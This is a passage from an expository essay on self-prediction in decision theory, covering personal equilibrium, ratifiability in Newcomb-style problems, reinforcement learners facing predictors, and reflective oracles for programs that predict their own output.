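Economists needed a theory of these problems because many ordinary motives depend on expectations. In 1989, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend on beliefs as well as on everyone's actions. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) credits them with pointing out that traditional game theory is poorly equipped to handle emotions, judgments of other people's intentions and concern about what others think.

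One example, from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's later survey, is a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she disappoints the driver. Suppose she has $20, gets 1 unit of utility from each dollar she keeps, and loses 2 units for each dollar her tip falls short of what he expects. If he expects $5, giving $5 leaves her with 15 units, while giving $4 or $6 leaves her with 14. Matching his expectation is also best for any other amount up to $20, so every tip from nothing to $20 is self-consistent. She would be best off if he expected nothing.

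The survey also describes an example by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which a couple choose separately between the opera and a boxing match. They would like to be together, but each also wants to repay kindness with kindness and spite with spite. In one equilibrium, both expect to meet at the boxing match, and each strictly prefers to go there. In another, he goes to the opera and she goes to the boxing match, each convinced that the other is deliberately spoiling the evening. She goes to the boxing match in both equilibria, but he strictly prefers boxing in one and opera in the other, so utilities assigned to the outcomes alone can't represent his preferences.

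Reciprocity also motivated the player who could either take 9 and leave the other player 1, or give him 9 and keep 1, and who wanted to do whatever he did not expect. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, her utility is her money plus a weight times the product of his kindness and hers. If he thinks she will take with probability *q*, his kindness in letting her decide is 4*q* − 2, while hers is −4 if she takes and 4 if she gives. With a weight of 1, taking is worth 17 − 16*q* and giving is worth 16*q* − 7. Her only self-consistent plan is to take with probability 3/4, where both acts are worth 5.

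In all these games, the belief that matters is someone else's. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that in the 1989 framework a player's utility could depend only on her beliefs about other players' strategies, so it seems impossible to fit their shopper into it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg remove this restriction by treating a plan as a belief about one's own behavior, separate from the behavior itself, so their framework also covers people who dislike falling short of their own expectations.

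### Personal equilibrium, with a shopper's numbers

A personal equilibrium is an equilibrium choice of a whole plan, which the person must be willing to carry out at every step.

The shopper who values a $120 pair of shoes at $100 has two pure personal equilibria, buying (worth −20) and leaving (worth 0). Kőszegi and Rabin also give a formula for a mixed equilibrium. If she expects to buy with probability *q*, buying is worth −20 − 260(1 − *q*) and leaving is worth −180*q*. Both are worth about −115 at *q* = 7/11. As in the agreeing case, there are three solutions and the mixed one is the worst.

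Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that a person who can make any plan she will follow should choose the best of her personal equilibria, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. This shopper's preferred equilibrium is not to buy. More generally, when the price is certain, the preferred equilibrium is to buy only if the shoes are worth at least their price, as in textbook economics. But an agent may not be able to select its best fixed point. Kőszegi doubts that a person who has become listless through low expectations can do so.

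Uncertain prices can leave her with only a bad equilibrium. Suppose the shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost $50, and she now feels losses nine times over rather than three, an extreme figure that makes the effect easy to see. She would like to plan never to buy, but she would certainly take the shoes if they were free, so she has to expect to own them at least half the time. Given that expectation, walking away from a $50 pair would be worth −450, because she would lose shoes she half expected to have, while buying them would be worth −350. She would therefore buy at $50 too, so she has to expect to buy at either price.

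Her only personal equilibrium is therefore to buy at both prices. On average she gains 75 from the shoes after paying for them. But her feelings about the price subtract 100, because whenever she pays $50 she compares it with the even chance of having paid nothing. Her total is −25, so she would have been better off if the shop had been closed. With these prices, this happens whenever she feels losses more than seven times as strongly as gains. With the original weight of three, her total is 50, so she is better off than if the shop had been closed.

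In 2007, Kőszegi and Rabin added choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, for decisions that people make well before the outcome, such as insuring against a distant risk. By the time the outcome arrives, the person has got used to her decision and compares what happens with what that decision led her to expect. She therefore chooses the plan that is best given that she will expect it, which is the commitment optimum. If the shopper could make a binding decision months ahead, she would choose never to buy.

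### When personal equilibria fail to exist

Kőszegi proves that a single person has a personal equilibrium if she can mix her options and her utility is continuous. Kőszegi and Rabin add that she then also has a preferred one. This is because the set of equilibria includes its boundary, which rules out an endless series of ever better equilibria with no best one.

Proving that a choice-acclimating optimum exists doesn't require a fixed-point theorem. If *V* is continuous and the set of plans is closed and bounded, *V* has a maximum, even if the agent can't randomize. If *V* has a jump, it may have no maximum. In the example where *A* is valuable only if the agent thought it less likely than *B*, committing to *A* 49% of the time is worth 0.745, and committing to it 49.9% of the time is worth 0.7495. The value keeps rising as the probability of *A* approaches 50% but drops to 0.25 at exactly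 50%, so there is no best commitment.

With several players, a self-prediction that comes true is less certain to exist. *Mechanism Design with News Utility* (2018) reports that Dato and colleagues examined all three concepts in finite games and found that equilibria can fail to exist. Choice-acclimating players make this especially difficult, because a coin toss between two different prospects exposes them to an extra chance of disappointment. If such a player likes two different prospects equally, she strictly prefers either one to a mixture of them. A game that can be solved only by her mixing the two therefore has no solution.

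In *On the existence of personal equilibria*, Carassus and Rásonyi (2025) extend the existence result to an investor who trades a risky asset over several periods and compares her final wealth with the wealth her strategy led her to expect. They prove that both a personal equilibrium and a preferred one exist, even when the investor can't fully hedge the risks in the market. Her strategy must specify what to hold after every possible price history, so they use Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

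Their investor can hold any amount of the asset, and her aversion to risk gives her exactly one best amount after each history. Her response is therefore a function, and it varies smoothly, so she doesn't need to toss coins. But the proof requires her feelings about gains and losses to change smoothly around zero, and those of Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper have a kink there. Carassus and Rásonyi leave that case for future research. They also note that personal equilibria need not be unique, and they don't know whether the preferred one is unique.

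Other economists avoid the fixed point by defining the reference point differently. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) derives the level against which a person measures gains and losses directly from her maximization problem, rather than from expectations that have to match her behavior. She doesn't have to find a forecast of herself that comes true, but her reference point is no longer a prediction.

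## What is ratifiability, and does it settle what an agent should do?

Philosophers reached the equilibrium choice through work on Newcomb's problem. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out a leading version of evidential decision theory, which he valued partly because it did not use the idea of causation. He concluded from Newcomb's problem that the theory sometimes recommends the wrong act, since he thought the agent should take both boxes. In the second edition (1983), he tried to correct this without appealing to causes by adding a test he called ratifiability.

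### Deciding and then acting

A decision is ratifiable, in Jeffrey's sense, if the chosen act has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent thinks he would have after finally deciding on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's less formal version: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

The test requires that an agent could decide on one act and perform another. If someone were certain that he would take one box, he would give taking both a probability of zero, and an evidential theorist couldn't tell him what taking both would indicate. Jeffrey therefore has the agent suppose that he has made a final decision but might still fail to carry it out, for example because he has a stroke, but not because he changes his mind.

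Suppose the agent facing the 99% predictor has finally decided to take only the opaque box. He is then 99% sure that it holds the million. If his hand slipped and he took both boxes, the slip would not be evidence of what the predictor had done, so taking both would be worth $991,000 and taking one $990,000. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. If he has decided to take both, he puts the chance of the million at 1%, and taking both is worth $11,000 against $10,000 for taking one. That decision is ratifiable, as Jeffrey wanted.

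He also applied the test to two prisoners who think alike and must each decide whether to confess. They serve four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects that the other has too, so if he slipped and stayed silent, he would expect ten years instead of four. Confessing is therefore ratifiable, and silence isn't. But the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested that whatever made one prisoner slip might make the other slip as well. If so, a prisoner who decided to confess but found himself silent would expect the other to be silent too, and to serve one year instead of four. Only silence would then be ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right, and according to Sobel he had turned against his own rule by the time he finished the second edition.

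Sobel finds it hard to believe in a slip that affects both prisoners at once, so he offers another example. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal advertisement flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if it influences him. Suppose he has finally decided to stay in his seat. If he then found himself going, the likely explanation would be the advertisement, so there would probably be popcorn. Staying therefore fails Jeffrey's test, and going passes it. Yet he should obviously stay, since he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

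In both examples, the trouble comes from treating a slip as evidence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, avoids it by first listing the states of the world that the agent can't influence, such as whether there is popcorn. Write *U(B | A)* for the expected utility of act *B*, using the probabilities the agent would give to those states on learning that it will do *A*. Then *A* is ratifiable if

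*U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)* for every alternative *B*.

With two acts, this is the condition *u(A, 1) ≥ u(B, 1)*, so a ratifiable pure action is the same as a pure equilibrium choice. The definition lets the man stay in his seat, and it favors confessing no matter what might cause a slip. But it requires the causal judgment Jeffrey was trying to avoid, because an agent has to say which states it can't influence. Skyrms observes that an agent with a list of those states can find the right act more simply by applying causal decision theory directly.

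Jeffrey later doubted that Newcomb problems are decisions at all. In his chapter *Decision*, he points out that if you know how strongly each act indicates each prediction, and how strongly each prediction indicates each act, the probabilities of your acts are already fixed. For example, if each act indicates the matching prediction with 99% probability, and vice versa, you must be exactly 50% likely to take one box, and deliberating can't change that. He thinks someone in this position is finding out what they are already committed to. This objection doesn't quite apply to the problem as most people now state it, which fixes only how reliably the acts indicate the predictions. But Jeffrey still doubts whether that reliability could stay constant while the agent makes up its mind.

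### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, introduced a problem in which neither pure action is ratifiable. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him they will meet again tomorrow. The man can stay or travel to Aleppo. Yesterday, Death predicted which city the man would be in, chose that city, and can't change it now. If the man is in the other city tomorrow, he lives. The figures here follow *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which values the man's life to him at $1,000.

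| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Goes to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability he gives to staying. Death is a perfect predictor, so *q* is also the probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is therefore worth 1,000(1 − *q*) and going is worth 1,000*q*. If he is sure he will do one, the other looks better by 1,000. This is an opposing case, and the only self-consistent prediction is *q* = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin is ratifiable because both acts are then worth 500, so he would gain nothing by abandoning the coin.

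If the journey costs *c* dollars, going is worth 1,000*q* − *c*, and the two acts are equally good when *q* = 1/2 + *c*/2,000.

| Cost of the journey | Ratifiable probability of staying | Value of either act |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 500 |
| $1 | 50.05% | 499.50 |
| $200 | 60% | 400 |
| $1,000 | 100% | 0 |

If the journey costs more, he is more likely to stay, so Death is more likely to be in Damascus. This added danger keeps the journey worth its price. At $1,000, the journey costs as much as his life is worth to him, and staying for certain becomes ratifiable.

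The values in the table assume that Death's city is independent of how the coin falls, but then Death foresees only the odds and is no longer a perfect predictor. *Cheating Death in Damascus* stipulates that Death also foresees how the coin will land, though the man can see no pattern in it. A causal theorist who tosses the coin then dies every time, and when the journey costs $1, he pays for it just under half the time. (Under functional decision theory, which the paper defends, he stays and saves the dollar.) Tossing the coin is still ratifiable, since the man knows that his toss doesn't affect where Death is, even though it doesn't help him.

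### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published several cases that he took to be counterexamples to causal decision theory. The best known concerns a man who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but he would much rather not die himself. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls him Johnny and supplies numbers. Pressing the button is worth 10 if Johnny is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pressing it is worth 0 either way. Johnny thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but he also thinks that pressing the button would be strong evidence that he is one. He puts the chance at 90% if he presses it and zero if he doesn't.

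A causal theorist who uses the 1% values pressing at 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, and so recommends it. If Johnny then decides to press, he should raise his estimate of the chance that he is a psychopath to 90%, which lowers the value of pressing to −89. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about that, but he objects to the causal theorist's advice because Johnny can foresee that he will regret taking it.

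Refusing is not ratifiable either. If Johnny is sure that he will leave the button alone, he is sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10. In the notation used so far, with *q* as the probability he gives to pressing,

*u(press, q) = 10 − 99q* and *u(refuse, q) = 0*.

The two are equal at *q* = 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius prints 10/110, but with his own figures pressing would still look slightly better there.)

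Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem Egan's example is for causal decision theory. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute the theory, Egan's don't either. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* agrees that the button case is no counterexample, since Egan and the causal theorist are describing different decision situations. But it grants that the theory can recommend unratifiable acts, and considers this a problem for an account of intentions, because deciding on such an act means forming an intention that the agent would immediately have reason to drop.

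That seems to me the part of Egan's case that survives. -->

### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms treats deliberation as a feedback process. The agent starts with some probabilities for its acts, works out which act looks best, and raises the probability of that act a little. This new self-prediction changes what the agent should believe about the predictor, or about itself, so it recalculates the utilities and repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

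Suppose the man in Damascus starts out 90% sure that he will stay, and the journey costs $1. Staying is then worth $100 and going $899. If he shifts his probability by one percentage point for every $40 of difference, it drops to about 70%, then 60%, then 55%, halving its distance from the ratifiable mix of 50.05% each time. If he shifts by one point for every $10, it drops to about 10%, returns to 90%, and swings between the two forever. So the process reaches the ratifiable mix only if the agent adjusts in small enough steps. Skyrms accepts that a short-sighted deliberator may never reach a decision.

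In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) uses the process to defend the causal theory. He argues that Egan misapplies the theory by having people decide before they have taken in all the available information about what their acts would cause. Pressing scores 8.9 at the start, but that score gives Johnny reason to think he will press, and therefore that he is a psychopath. He should keep recalculating until he has nothing more to learn this way, which happens at 10/99.

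At that point, Johnny rates the two acts equally. *Cheating Death in Damascus* reports that Joyce permits either act in such cases. This is awkward, because as soon as Johnny decides to press, he again has strong evidence that he is about to kill himself. Similarly, the man in Damascus may pay a dollar to travel to a city where he is sure to die.

Arntzenius avoids permitting these acts by no longer assessing acts at all. He treats a mixed decision as the probabilities a person has for her own acts when she finishes deliberating, rather than as a plan to toss a coin. On his view, decision theory is only a theory of what those probabilities should be. He admits that this is odd. Johnny can use the theory to work out how confident he should be that he will press the button, but not whether to press it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a related idea, that someone facing an unstable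 problem ought to be in a state of indecision.

Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's proposal calculates expected utility incorrectly in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. The choice of method matters in the button case. If Johnny presses with probability 10/99, the formula for a mixed action gives a value of 0, because it treats whether he is a psychopath as independent of whether he presses. But Johnny believes that if he does press, he is 90% likely to be a psychopath. Averaging over what he expects to happen gives 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, which is worse than refusing.

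### Why a self-aware agent might have to choose a ratifiable act

Skyrms also proves that ratifiability can follow from what an agent knows about how it will decide, so it is more than a piece of advice. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some information, or just think for a while, and then take whichever act has the highest expected utility. If it also knows which act it would take after each thing it might learn, including how it would break ties, then it is already certain that it will perform a ratifiable act.

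The proof is that if the agent would take *A* after learning any one of several things, then *A* is best given each of them, so it is also best when the agent knows only that one of them is true. In this setup, the agent learns exactly this when it finds out that it will take *A*.

In Newcomb's problem, this means that an agent who knows it is a causal theorist is sure from the beginning that it will take both boxes. In a problem with no ratifiable act, such an agent can't exist, because there is nothing it could correctly be certain of doing. Skyrms's example is a "Mean Demon", who predicts which of two acts you will choose and arranges for you to lose 50 or 100 by choosing it, when you would have lost nothing by choosing the other. If you can't randomize in this problem, you can't know both that you will maximize expected utility and how you will break ties. Skyrms says that this kind of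 self-knowledge "flirts with paradox".

### Four objections

The most obvious objection to a rule of choosing only ratifiable acts is that there may not be any, as in the Mean Demon. *Back to ratificationism?* describes adding such a rule to causal decision theory as a popular response to unstable problems in the early 1980s, and points out that the rule recommends nothing when no act is ratifiable. Mixed actions usually solve this, since Kakutani's theorem guarantees a self-consistent mix when utilities are continuous. For an agent that can't mix, Skyrms suggests ignoring ratifiability and taking the act with the highest expected utility now, even if the agent can foresee regretting it.

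There may also be too many ratifiable acts. Skyrms's "Nice Demon" rewards you for doing what he predicted, as in the agreeing case, and gives you 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. If you start out 90% sure that you will take the first, it is worth 0.9 to you and the second only 0.2, so deliberating leads you to the first act, which is the worse of the two. Arntzenius adds the requirement that an ideally rational person's equilibrium be no worse than any other. He also drops the idea that she reaches it by deliberating, and says she is in equilibrium all along. This secures the better result by definition, but it doesn't help an agent that starts with the wrong expectation.

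A ratifiable act can also be much worse than one that isn't. Evidential theorists say this about Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and Arntzenius supports them with another example. A predictor could enrich people who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing what was in both boxes. Neither causal nor evidential theorists would leave it, so they would stay poor, but he doesn't think this shows that they are irrational.

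That answer is less convincing when the causal theorist doesn't want the ratifiable act either. *Back to ratificationism?* describes a problem whose only ratifiable option pays one cent. In a similar problem, a gray box always holds a cent. If an accurate predictor expects you to open the gray box, it leaves a white box and a black box empty. If it expects you to open the white or the black one, it puts $999,000 in that box and $1,000,000 in the other. The gray box is the only ratifiable pure action, because if you settle on white or black, the other looks $1,000 better. But nobody should take a cent to avoid regretting a missed $1,000. Mixing helps here too, because an even chance of white and black is ratifiable, and either box then has an expected value of $999,500.

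Whether an agent has a ratifiable option can therefore depend on whether it can randomize, and a predictor can interfere with that. In a footnote, Skyrms notes that the demon might foresee that you will randomize, or foresee the result, and that randomizing might carry a large enough penalty to make any pure action preferable. The effect depends on what the penalty is for. Suppose Death fines the man 600 for using a coin. At even odds, the coin is worth −100, while staying or going without it is worth 500, so he has a reason to put the coin away and no ratifiable option is left. Suppose instead that Death fines him 600 for having been *predicted* to use a coin. By the time he chooses, he has lost the money whatever he does, so the coin is still ratifiable. But it is worth −100, which is less than the 0 he would get from certain death with no fine.

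Arntzenius excludes predictors that react abruptly to whether someone's final probabilities are mixed, because he thinks the laws of physics are probably continuous and no physical system could behave that way. Excluding them preserves his proof that an equilibrium exists, but a predictor whose fines rise steeply and smoothly can still make the equilibrium almost as bad for the agent.

### Making ratifiability a matter of degree

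Some philosophers respond by asking how far an act falls short of being ratifiable. In *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), David James Barnett argues that one option can be preferable to another even when every option is unratifiable. A simple way to measure the shortfall is to suppose that the agent has decided on an act and ask how much better the alternative would then look.

| Problem | Act | Shortfall |
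|---|---|---|
| Damascus, with a $1 journey | Stay | 999 |
| | Go | 1,001 |
| Psychopath button | Refuse | 10 |
| | Press | 89 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | −1,000 |
| | Take one box | 1,000 |

Choosing the option with the smallest shortfall gives definite and fairly attractive advice, and no one has to toss a coin. The man keeps his dollar, Johnny does not press the button, and the causal theorist still takes both boxes.

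Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory reaches the same verdicts by another calculation. It sets a benchmark for each state of the world, such as the average value of the options in that state. It then scores each act by the expected difference between the act's value and the benchmark, using the probabilities of the states given that act. With two options and an average as the benchmark, an act's score is minus one half of its shortfall, so the two methods agree. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, reports that benchmark theory seems to give the causal theorists' answer where they are right, as in cases where a gene causes both a habit and a disease, and the evidential theorists' answer where Egan's examples favor them.

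With three options, the benchmark can favor the wrong option. Suppose Johnny has a third option that is just like refusing, except that it is 10,000 worse for him if he is a psychopath. He has no reason to take it, but it lowers the average for the state in which he is a psychopath to about −3,367. Pressing, at −100, now looks excellent by comparison. Its score rises from −44.5 to about 2,941, while refusing scores about −3. A defender can leave pointless options out of the average, but then needs a rule for identifying them.

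The shortfall also doesn't measure how good an outcome is overall. Suppose that if the predictor expects *A*, you get 2 for taking *A* and 0 for taking *B*, and if it expects *B*, you get 10 for *A* and 11 for *B*. Both acts are ratifiable, *A* by a margin of 2 and *B* by a margin of 1. The graded rule therefore favors *A*, although an agent that correctly expected to take *B* would get 11 instead of 2.

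### Machines that learn from a predictor

An agent may reach a ratifiable choice without reasoning about its own decisions. A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which acts bring rewards. A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. Its policy gives the probability that it takes each act in each situation.

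Researchers normally assume that the environment responds only to what the learner does. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), where both the reward and the next state can depend on the policy as well as on the act. The reward from a single choice is then another case of *u(a, q)*, where *q* is the learner's actual probability of taking *A*, whether or not the learner estimates that probability.

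They proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Roughly, if the policy converges, so does the environment's response to it, and a learner that keeps trying every act eventually estimates correctly what each one earns under that policy. If some other act earns more, the learner starts to take it, so the policy had not converged.

Suppose a predictor reads the learner's policy in Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box with probability *q*, the probability that the learner takes only that box. Taking only the opaque box earns an average of $1,000,000*q*, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so the learner drifts toward taking both. As it does, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, until the learner is earning $1,000 a round. Always taking only the opaque box would have earned $1,000,000 a round. So in some environments, such a learner can't converge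 to any optimal policy and instead approaches the equilibrium choice.

Bell and colleagues also showed that their setting always contains a ratifiable policy, but that learners can't always reach one and so never settle in some environments. Death in Damascus illustrates why this might happen. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the higher estimate is never close to an even mix of staying and going. It stays in Damascus until its estimate for staying falls below its estimate for going, then goes to Aleppo until the order reverses, and the cycle repeats.

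The result depends on what the predictor responds to. If it predicts each individual choice with 99% accuracy, instead of responding only to the learner's probability of making each choice, then the learner earns far more on average in rounds where it takes one box than in rounds where it takes both. The same program that took both boxes before would now learn to take one. Because it compares average rewards, whether it looks like a causal or an evidential decision theorist depends on the correlations in its experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had earlier tested basic learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that they learned the acts with the highest expected utility.

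Later researchers have used the 2021 result as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes one for simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems. Infra-Bayesian agents allow for the possibility that none of their exact hypotheses about the world is true. They keep a range of probability estimates instead of one, and rate each policy by its lowest expected reward across that range. Because they rate policies, they can compare always taking one box with always taking both, and account for the predictor's different response to each.

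## Can a program predict its own output?

A learner can drift toward a ratifiable policy without estimating what it will do. A program that does try to estimate this faces a long-known problem. Suppose a program works out whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the other digit. Any definite forecast it can consult will be wrong. The program is in an opposing case and has no way to choose at random.

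### How a program can refer to itself

A program can produce a complete description of itself without storing its whole text, so it doesn't need to contain a description that includes itself. It can store the text of its instructions, and those instructions can print the stored text twice, once inside quotation marks and once as ordinary code. The output is the entire program. Programmers call this quining, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that any program can obtain its own source code in a similar way.

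A program that has its own source code can't predict its output just by running that code, because the copy would reach the same step and start another copy, and none of them would ever finish.

Two programs that try to predict each other have the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's code. If each could predict the other correctly, whichever program was about to lose would change its choice, so no pair of choices is consistent with both predictions.

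More powerful machines don't solve this. Theorists often imagine giving a program an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. For example, a halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. A program with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, but it can't in general predict programs that, like itself, use a halting oracle.

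### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues get around the obstacle with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query to it consists of a program *M*, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a threshold *p*, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query means "Is the probability that *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. For programs that are certain to stop and output 1 or 0, the oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

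- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle always answers 1.
- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The probability in these rules is the one *M* has when it consults this same oracle, so the definition is circular. The oracle also makes a fresh random choice each time a program consults it, even for the same query.

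Let the contrary program, *C*, query the oracle on whether *C* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If *x* is the chance that the oracle answers yes, *C* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and *C* would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and *C* would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *C* must output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which means the oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss.

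The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. If *C* queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7 and outputs the opposite of the answer, it outputs 1 exactly 70% of the time and the oracle answers yes 30% of the time.

A program might try to detect the randomness by asking twice and outputting 0 only if both answers are yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*². This again has to be exactly 1/2, so the oracle answers yes about 71% of the time. By asking about a series of thresholds, a program can also estimate its own probability of outputting 1 to any precision. But no number of queries can reliably determine which side of 1/2 a probability is on if it might be exactly 1/2. So the program can't make its behavior jump at 1/2, which is the kind of jump that left some opposing cases with no self-consistent prediction.

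*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that covers programs that may run forever without producing any output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise never stops. The oracle may then treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 30% to 50%. In effect, it divides the remaining 20% between the two outputs in any proportion.

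### Why such an oracle exists

The contrary program is only one of infinitely many programs, and a single oracle has to follow the rules for all of them at once. To prove that one can, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a huge table that lists the oracle's chance of answering yes to each query and each program's chance of outputting 1. They then give rules for revising any such table:

- The revised chance of a yes is 1 if the old table puts the program's probability above the threshold and 0 if it puts it below. If the two are equal, any chance will do.
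- To revise a program's own entry, look one step ahead, treating the program after that step as another program in the table. After an ordinary step, copy that program's entry. After a coin toss or a query to the oracle, take the average of the two possible continuations, weighted by their chances.

A table that counts as a revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. Since the table has infinitely many entries, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to show that such a table exists. The theorem applies because the rules allow any chance of a yes when the probability equals the threshold. Without that freedom, no values for the contrary program's entries would be consistent.

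The proof gives no method for finding the table, but Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn the problem into an ordinary game for certain finite sets of queries. Each query has a player whose payoff is *p* for answering no and the program's probability of outputting 1 for answering yes. Other players supply independent copies of each answer, in case a program makes the same query more than once. Any method of finding a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', gives the oracle's answers. The game for just the contrary program has three players.

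### Why the oracle can only be approximated

No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query. A contrary program could then calculate the probability of a yes to the question about itself, output 0 if the result was above 1/2, and output 1 otherwise. Its output would be definite, but the oracle would answer the question about it wrongly at least some of the time. The contrary program can't do this with a real reflective oracle because it receives only the answers, not their probabilities.

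Even so, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. The paper compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which you can stop whenever you like for a preliminary answer. But you can't tell how far that answer is from the final one.

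This is possible because a computer can eventually detect any mistake in a proposed oracle. Suppose a proposed table says that the oracle sometimes answers no to a query, although the program outputs 1 with a probability above the threshold. If you simulate the program for long enough, using the table for the oracle's answers, the confirmed probability of a 1 will pass the threshold. A computer can therefore go through rough versions of the table in a fixed order, always using the earliest one it hasn't refuted, and fill in more detail over time. It eventually rejects every bad version. Because at least one reflective oracle exists, some version always remains, so each entry eventually settles.

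A program can still contradict one of the preliminary guesses, for example by computing the thousandth guess about itself and doing the opposite. But that is an ordinary program with a definite output, and later guesses about it will be correct.

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. An oracle's answers about programs that never stop can be arbitrary, so they could encode any infinite sequence of digits, including one that no computer can approximate.

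### What an agent gets from the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use a single query to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. Scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and call its two acts 1 and 0. A helper program simulates what each act would cause and outputs 1 with probability

*½ · [u(1) − u(0) + 1]*,

where *u(1)* and *u(0)* are the expected utilities of the two acts. This is greater than 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the helper's probability is above 1/2 and performs the act that matches the answer. If the acts are equally good, the oracle may choose at random, and so the agent does too.

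The simulated world may contain other copies of the agent. Take the opposing case, with its utilities halved to fit the scale, and suppose a predictor runs a second copy of the agent's program to make its prediction. *A* is then worth 1/2 if the copy takes *B*, *B* is worth 1 if the copy takes *A*, and the other combinations are worth nothing. If the program takes *A* with probability *q*, the helper outputs 1 with probability ¾(1 − *q*). This equals 1/2 only when *q* is 1/3, so the agent takes *A* a third of the time. This equilibrium choice is worth less than the commitment optimum, so perfectly accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee the best available result.

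In the agreeing case, the same calculation gives the helper a probability of ¼(3*q* + 1). The oracle's rules now allow it to always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes a third of the time. The agent gets 2, 1 or 2/3 on the original scale, depending on which of these the oracle does. Nothing in the agent's code or utilities makes it more likely to get the 2, because the agent just acts on the oracle's answer.

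The same is true when there are several agents. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. An oracle therefore removes the circularity partly by fixing something the theory left open, such as which equilibrium the agents play. This matters whenever a designer uses an oracle to solve a circular objective, including a shutdown objective.

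The result also requires every player to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate players, although they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. They find it more sensible for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, which is the case relevant to self-prediction.

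### The grain of truth problem

So far, the agent has known how its world works. An agent that has to learn this starts with a prior, an initial probability for each hypothesis it considers. If its prior gives the truth a positive probability and it updates by Bayes' rule, its predictions will converge to the correct ones. The economists Kalai and Lehrer, who studied this condition in repeated games in 1993, said such a prior contains a grain of truth.

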